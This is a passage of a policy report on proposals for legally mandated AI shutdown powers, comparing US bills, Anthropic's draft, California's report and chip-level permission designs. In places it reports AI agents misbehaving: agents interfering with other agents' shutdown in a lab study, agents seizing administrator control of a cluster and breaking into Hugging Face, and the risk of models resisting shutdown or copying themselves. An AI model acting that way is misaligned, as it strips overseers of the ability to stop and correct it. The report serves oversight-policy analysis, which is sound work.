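Other proposals would restrict AI before a shutdown is needed. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review each of the most powerful models before release, extendable once by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* (2026). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would cover systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities",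 and would make a shutdown power for such systems unnecessary if everyone obeyed it.

### The Senate talks, the White House accord and Anthropic's draft

For a few weeks in September, a bipartisan Senate bill seemed to have the best chance of passing. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating it with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted sources who thought it the only viable option before 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on 14 September that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the senators could even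 introduce a bill before the November election.

The White House preferred voluntary commitments. In September it backed an agreement with AI companies on safety principles, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* (2026). The agreement contains no stop provision. Schiff argued in October that such promises cannot last, because companies that put safety first risk falling behind those that don't. This is a good reason for a binding rule, but it doesn't by itself show that the rule should be a shutdown power.

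Anthropic, which had lost two products to a government order in June, offered lawmakers a draft bill with a much narrower power. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

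Had this draft been law in June, officials would have had to convince a judge that the bypass Amazon reported threatened a disaster of that size. Anthropic would benefit from this requirement, but the dispute over how serious the bypass was also shows why someone independent might review the evidence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

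Anthropic's damage threshold is ten times the one in the Kill Switch Act. Anthropic's draft also concerns a future risk, while the Kill Switch Act concerns a past incident. A model that had accidentally caused $200 million of damage, and was unlikely to do worse, would therefore fall only under the Kill Switch Act.

### California's November report

On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered two California agencies to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. His requests include a way to require a kill switch and a longer list of incidents that companies must report, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

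The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, covers several things the federal bills omit. State officials could order a halt if they had strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and seek a temporary injunction.

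The least-restrictive rule would have made a difference in June. Officials could not have demanded that everyone lose access if they could have removed the danger by blocking one kind of request, as Anthropic's new classifier later did. But someone must judge quickly which measure is sufficient, and in the first hours of an emergency officials may have only the developer's assessment to rely on.

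The report also provides for ending an order once the imminent danger has passed. Perez found no such provision in existing instruments, so even this short rule is an advance. The rule's effect would depend largely on who had to prove that the danger was over. After every order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate, draw lessons and update its safety guidance.

The state would step in only if the company failed to act. CalMatters explains that the power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* (2026), an article in an Emirati newspaper, adds cases in which the company is unable to act. This approach makes sense when a company has noticed the problem and is dealing with it, but works less well when a company doesn't think it has a problem, as with OpenAI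 on 27 June. Officials might have to warn the company first and wait for its response, and the report would then need to specify how long they should wait.

Developers would have to prepare for a shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "verified risk-containment protocols". According to Al Bayan, companies and their cloud providers would agree on these protocols, which would cover halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent bodies would test them regularly, checking among other things whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

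These protocols would cover more of the places where someone can stop an agent than the Kill Switch Act does. In the wholesaler's case, a cloud company might be able to shut down both the program and the second agent, which the model's developer cannot do. But the protocols would bind large developers, and the wholesaler's software company rents its servers separately, so it is unclear whether the protocols would cover those servers. According to the report, models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable, and a complete shutdown should be a last resort.

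Companies would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours, compared with 15 days now, and within 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. They would also have to report more kinds of incident. If OpenAI had reported the events of 27 June within 48 hours, California would have known about them by 29 June, twelve days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. This is a better result than the Kill Switch Act's deadline would have produced, but this assumes that OpenAI would have recognised the events as an incident.

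California would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. As with the SAFE AI Act, a state agency might use the cap to require more human review of research agents. The report deals only with catastrophic risks, so neither the cap nor the shutdown power would help a business whose AI purchasing agent got out of control.

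### Prospects and comparison

The California recommendations have no legal force until legislators act on them. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Federal law could override a state shutdown power. The Senate negotiators' draft would have overridden state AI laws, and Anthropic's proposal would override some. The three federal proposals that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in force.

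Bills that the US Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. A shutdown bill with sponsors from both parties therefore probably does not have a good chance of becoming law, though its chance is better than its place among a dozen competing proposals might suggest.

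The table also includes the South Korean outline of 30 November for a law to protect users of AI services. A dash means that neither a proposal's text nor published accounts of it describe such a provision.

| Proposal | Running-time limit | Oversight duty | Stop capability | Who may order a stop | Condition for restart | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | None | Required of large developers | Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | None | Introduced in the House |
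| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | – | – | Required for advanced models | Nobody; the company decides | – | Fast-track passage blocked in the Senate |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | – | Guidelines on monitoring agents | Guidelines on controlling agents | – | – | Introduced in the House |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | – | Outside assessments | – | Secretary of Commerce, on imminent catastrophic risk | – | Introduced in the House; Trahan has since revised it |
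| FRONTIER Act, revised | – | Outside assessments | – | Federal government | – | Proposed, with no formal Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | – | Outside assessments | – | Federal government, mainly by refusing approval | – | Proposed in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | – | CAISI may set levels of human oversight | – | Secretary of Commerce | – | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
| Senate negotiators' draft | – | – | – | Federal government | – | Talks stalled in September |
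| Anthropic's draft | – | Outside assessments | – | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | – | Shown to lawmakers by October |
| California report | – | Outside assessments; possible cap on self-improvement | Developers must demonstrate it | State officials, subject to court review | Imminent danger has passed | Recommendations awaiting a bill |
| South Korean outline | – | User confirms important actions | Required for agents | – | – | Outline presented by a research group |

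## Whether mandated stops would work, and who should control them

A company that receives an order to stop an AI agent may control only part of it. The order may also come too late or cut off a hospital along with the agent, and a government could use the same power against a company it dislikes. Most of these objections have workable answers. The most ambitious proposal, processors that run only while somebody keeps renewing their permission, depends on hardware that does not exist yet.

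### Getting several companies to stop one agent

Different companies control the six sites where someone can halt an agent, so an order to one company may leave the agent running. Perez would require each company to keep a working way to stop an agent at its own site and to use it when the regulator orders it to.

In an emergency, the agency that oversees a system could also give orders to companies that no AI law in force covers, including firms that supply computing power, services that host models, and gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. It could do so only to prevent serious and imminent harm, and it would have to limit the disruption to other users and identify the activity to stop.

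Perez would also require an interruption plan before an agent goes into use. The plan would bind everyone whose cooperation is needed to stop the agent. The wholesaler's plan might have listed the agent's credentials, the server that runs the second agent, and the scheduling service, along with who would cancel each, so the manager would have had a list to work through at two in the morning.

Perez uses the Conficker computer worm, which began to spread in November 2008, to show the limits of voluntary cooperation. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant said afterwards that nobody could force the members to do anything, because they would have quit. The EU AI Act already requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the technical access it needs to comply with the Act, so adding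 a clause on stopping would be a fairly small change.

However, the plan would be expensive for small users. A wholesaler can't negotiate with a bank and a dozen suppliers before it tries out a purchasing agent. A more realistic rule would make cloud companies, model developers and sellers of agent software offer a standard way to stop agents, and would require full plans only for agents that could do serious harm.

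Some companies already sell part of this shutdown capability. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from MuleSoft, which is part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava says some customers are asking for similar powers in their contracts with AI vendors. Such contracts protect the customer but not an outsider whose systems the agent breaks into.

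Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, calls a universal switch nearly impossible and compares it to shutting down the internet globally. He is probably right, but his objection doesn't apply to Perez's plan or the main bills, which would stop only particular systems. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, which quotes Rebholz, also reports a simpler suggestion from Jim Sherlock, another security specialist. He suggests that companies could give agents credentials that expire after a set time, which cloud services already offer. This would limit unsupervised running time without any new law or hardware. If the credentials of the wholesaler's agent had expired at midnight, it could not have placed its first wrong order at 1 a.m.

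### Copies that the developer cannot reach

A developer can't stop a copy of its model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own machines. Perez found no instrument on AI addressed to the hubs that host models for download, and an order to a hub would only prevent new downloads.

Perez's emergency orders would still cover many of these copies. A large model needs powerful hardware, which many users rent, and the company that owns the servers can shut them down whether or not the model is open, but someone would first have to identify the customer running the agent. If the copy runs on privately owned machines, officials would have to find the owner. Until then, the best option would be to revoke the agent's credentials for banks, email and other services, which an agent with an open model needs as much as any other.

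There are also good reasons to want a model that nobody else can switch off. Hugging Face, for example, investigated the July break-in with a model running on its own machines. A shutdown order against a commercial developer would not have affected that model.

Careless use of a shutdown power could also push customers towards models that are harder to stop. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, warns that every unpredictable interruption of American models gives customers a reason to move to Chinese ones, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. Some of these can be downloaded, and downloaded copies are much harder to shut down.

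### Systems that interfere with a shutdown

Financial Express reported that in a September 2026 laboratory study of 17 AI models, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Perez searched a database of real incidents and found only two in which a system resisted being stopped, but most of the incidents in the database did not involve agents.

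Whether a shutdown needs the model's cooperation depends on where the switch is. An instruction to stop works only if the model complies. A cloud company can shut down the server without the model's cooperation, provided the agent has no access to the company's controls. Perez would therefore keep three things independent of the agent: checking that a stop command is genuine, confirming the sender's authority to give it, and carrying it out.

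That separation can fail. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of one of the company's computing clusters in July, and a stop that depended on that cluster's own controls might not have worked. A company would need to test its switch assuming that the agent has more access than it should. For agents that control physical equipment, Perez would require a clearly marked manual control, like the stop button on an escalator, that anyone nearby can use without a password. Such a control works only if it is in the same place as the danger.

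### Customers who depend on a model

Switching off a widely used model can harm people who had nothing to do with the problem. Legion LegalTech, which Rasser identifies as the customer that sued over the June directive against Anthropic, told the court that losing access was making its business less viable. A hospital or bank could suffer more serious harm in a few hours.

Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, proposes a new agency that could choose from a range of responses:

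| What the agency finds | What it could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A fix and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Conditions on use, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and better safeguards |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

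For a credible and acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim before imposing a temporary measure, and would then have to issue a written decision within 30 days. Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would be checking one specific claim about a model it had reviewed before release. But the government's existing testing centre has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would need $84 million a year.

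This procedure would have suited the dispute over Anthropic's models, where officials feared future misuse. It is too slow for agents that are already doing damage, as OpenAI's were at Hugging Face. In a case like that, somebody has to halt the agents first and review the decision later. Suspending one customer's account harms few other people, so it should require much less evidence than withdrawing a model from everyone.

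Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to maintain a minimum service if their AI system is stopped. Rules for each sector would set the minimum, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or supplying water. Perez notes that existing American continuity rules for these sectors cover emergencies and recovery but do not require organisations to be able to work without AI. The hospital with the overnight medication agent would need enough staff and a manual procedure to get essential orders to its wards until morning. These would also help in an ordinary outage, so they could be worth paying for even if officials rarely ordered a halt. The regulator would also need a plan, in case it has to stop a system it relies on.

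Perez also proposes delaying the point at which certain actions become final. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, and a storage service could keep deleted files recoverable for a time. If the wholesaler's suppliers had treated each order as provisional for two hours, the manager could have cancelled all thirty after the phone call at two. Perez would limit these delays to actions that could do enough harm to justify them, and make exceptions where waiting is dangerous, as it could be with an urgent medication order.

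### Abuse by governments

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers' plans for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off, and when it is justified. The bills in Congress do name an official, but they differ on which one and on whether that official can act before any harm has occurred.

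One argument for giving a government the power to stop AI systems is that companies can't stop each other's. ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, points out in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer who notices a serious problem in a competitor's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. The group also suggests an international switch.

The June directive shows why companies might distrust a government with this power. Anthropic had tried to restrict the uses of its models, and in March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. When the Commerce Department acted in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated. Rozenshtein says the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. None of this proves that the order was retaliation, but Anthropic had no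 written findings that could settle the question. Rasser argues that even a sound technical case needed a proper process.

Several safeguards would make abuse harder. Perez would require every emergency order to state its reasons, the conditions for restarting the system, and who may certify that the company has met them. The order would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary, and those affected could get a prompt review. Rasser would put the burden of proof on the government throughout, with court review and independent checks of its evidence.

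Expiry is probably the most valuable of these, because officials have to return with evidence to keep a model offline. If an order has no end date, they can keep the model offline by doing nothing, and the company has to persuade them to lift the order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could challenge an order, but the order would have no end date. Court review is useful too, but judges may be reluctant to second-guess officials on national security, especially when the evidence is classified.

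The question of when a stop is justified is harder because the developer usually has most of the evidence and a financial interest in keeping the system running. Perez suggests three changes to the EU AI Act to give more weight to what customers know:

- A deployer could see the provider's records of how it tested the system.
- Reports of serious incidents would go to the regulator and the provider at the same time, instead of to the provider first.
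- Credible evidence from a deployer would oblige the regulator to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

At the hospital, the nurse's discovery of the doubled doses would then start a process that the supplier could not delay. Perez also wants outside evaluators to have an enforceable right to inspect models and challenge the developer's findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily promised outside evaluators access, but they could withdraw it more easily than if evaluators had a legal right to it.

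### Hijacking by attackers

An attacker who gained control of a shutdown mechanism could use it to cut off banks or power companies. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece, calls a mandatory kill switch a backdoor, a weakness built into a system on purpose. The US National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while guaranteeing the government access. Within a year, researchers found a serious flaw in it.

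The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker than it looks. As the piece acknowledges, the chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, as Anthropic did within hours in June. An attacker with enough access to those servers could do the same, whether or not the law required a switch. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials send an order to the company rather than operate a switch themselves.

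The risk would increase if the law required a channel that let outsiders halt systems automatically. Perez warns that a system that obeys anyone who plausibly asks can be taken over as easily as stopped, so each command would need proof of who sent it and of their authority to order that particular stop. Spreading the power to order stops among several companies helps prevent any one company from having sole control, but it gives an attacker more people to impersonate.

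CyberScoop's point about foreign customers is harder to answer. European governments already worry that Washington could shut down American technology, and a legal duty to keep a shutdown switch ready would add to that worry. Rasser thinks a transparent process that courts can review would reassure allies. Such a process would probably help, but a European hospital using American AI would still depend on decisions by American officials and judges.

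### Processors that need permission to keep running

A processor could be built to stop unless somebody regularly renewed its permission to run. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a design with thousands of small security circuits on each chip. Renewal would work in four steps:

1. A circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever grants permission.
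2. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number and sends it back.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance of operations.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. Nobody can reuse an old licence, because the circuit generates a new number each time. Each circuit performs a task the chip needs, so an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. The circuits would take up little space. Ten thousand of them, at 40,000 transistors each, would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip.

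An allowance of operations is effectively a time limit for a chip working at full speed:

running time = permitted operations ÷ operations per second

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would use up an allowance of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations in one day. At half that speed, the allowance would last two days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a licence could also be set directly in clock time. A train's alerter works similarly, applying the brakes unless the driver responds in time.

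Petrie chose this design because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. An ordinary shutdown power works only if somebody decides to use it, and Perez's incident data suggest that people often fail to use a stop they have. With renewable permission, the chip would stop unless somebody decided to let it continue.

A renewable chip licence would be a crude limit on unsupervised agents, because it covers one chip and an agent's requests can go to a different chip. The authoriser receives a random number that contains no information about what any agent is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making renewal depend on reports of the chip's activity or location, which would give the authoriser something to examine. Otherwise, the authoriser could end up renewing licences out of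 habit.

It would also be slow. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down chips everywhere. OpenAI's agents could have broken into Hugging Face well before such a licence expired. Shorter licences would stop an agent sooner but would make any fault at the authoriser much more disruptive. The mechanism is better suited to training runs that last for weeks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could use on such runs.

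*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes the option of letting a chip that lacks a valid licence run at reduced capacity instead of stopping completely. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that halting a whole chip is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same system. It favours slowing AI work only when necessary.

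### How close the hardware is

Nobody has a working prototype of Petrie's design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this kind of on-chip control as technically plausible but still in need of research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop it, and that the new chips would take four more years to become widespread. If the work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper came out, the chips would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Older chips would keep running without the control, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that they would make up a significant share of global computing capacity during the transition.

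A software update might bring a weaker version to current chips sooner. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Ansari points out that engineers designed those counters to find faults, not to resist tampering. They might be adequate for a cloud company that wants to comply, but much less so for an owner trying to evade the limit.

Chip makers object to any kill switch in their chips. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also lists medical scanners and air traffic radar as equipment using the company's processors. A rule limited to chips in large AI data centres would avoid most of that equipment, though some hospitals would still depend on services that run there.

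The security objection applies differently to renewable permission, which has no "off" command for an attacker to send. An attacker could still destroy the keys that sign licences, which would eventually disable every chip, or steal the keys and grant unlimited permission. Petrie's remedies include backup keys in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a requirement that several parties sign together. These reduce the danger, but the keys would remain an extremely attractive target.

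The industry has also said that a simpler requirement might not be feasible. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify where advanced chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't confirm this, but it has since said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

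This is a reason to be sceptical of the industry's claims about feasibility, but finding a chip is much easier than building one that nobody can run without permission. The Chip Security Act would not let anyone disable a chip. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to include the act in the annual defence bill. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before going online.

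### Who would renew the permission

Under the proposals, the manufacturer, a national regulator or a group of countries would control mandated stops. A manufacturer knows the chips best, but would gain power over customers who had already bought them. A US regulator would have the same power over foreign data centres, which European governments fear.

Several countries could share the keys. If any three of five had to sign each licence, the chips would stop only if three refused, and no country could shut them down or keep them running on its own. This is the best protection against abuse by one government, but the five would first have to agree on what justified a refusal, and a deadlock would also stop the chips.

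Renewable permission also weakens the safeguards that Perez proposes for shutdown orders. An official could stop a company by failing to renew its licence, without issuing an order that includes reasons and an expiry date. A law would therefore have to treat a refusal or a long delay as an order, with the same right to reasons and a prompt review. It might also require renewal unless the authoriser had specific grounds to refuse. That would protect companies, but it would bring the system closer to the usual default, in which chips keep running until someone objects.

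### Which objections defeat a mandate

Developers cannot stop every copy of an open model, so any mandate that relies on them to do so would fail. Requiring processors to stop working unless their permission to run is renewed would also fail for at least the next several years, because the hardware isn't ready. Neither problem is a good argument against requiring companies to keep and test a way to stop the models and agents that run on servers they control.

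Agents act too quickly for a mandate to rely mainly on government orders. If an agent finishes overnight, before anyone has reported it, an official can't prevent most of the damage. A mandate would therefore also need to require automatic limits and give someone at the company the authority to stop the agent without waiting for the government.

Split control, interference, dependence and hijacking affect whom a law should bind, where the switch should be and how widely it should act, but they don't show that having no switch would be safer. The strongest objection to a mandate is the risk of government abuse, because a government could use a shutdown power to cut off millions of people for political reasons. But this objection applies only to the power to order a stop. If legislators can't agree on expiry dates and independent review, they could still require companies to build and test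 the switch, and let a judge decide when to order its use.
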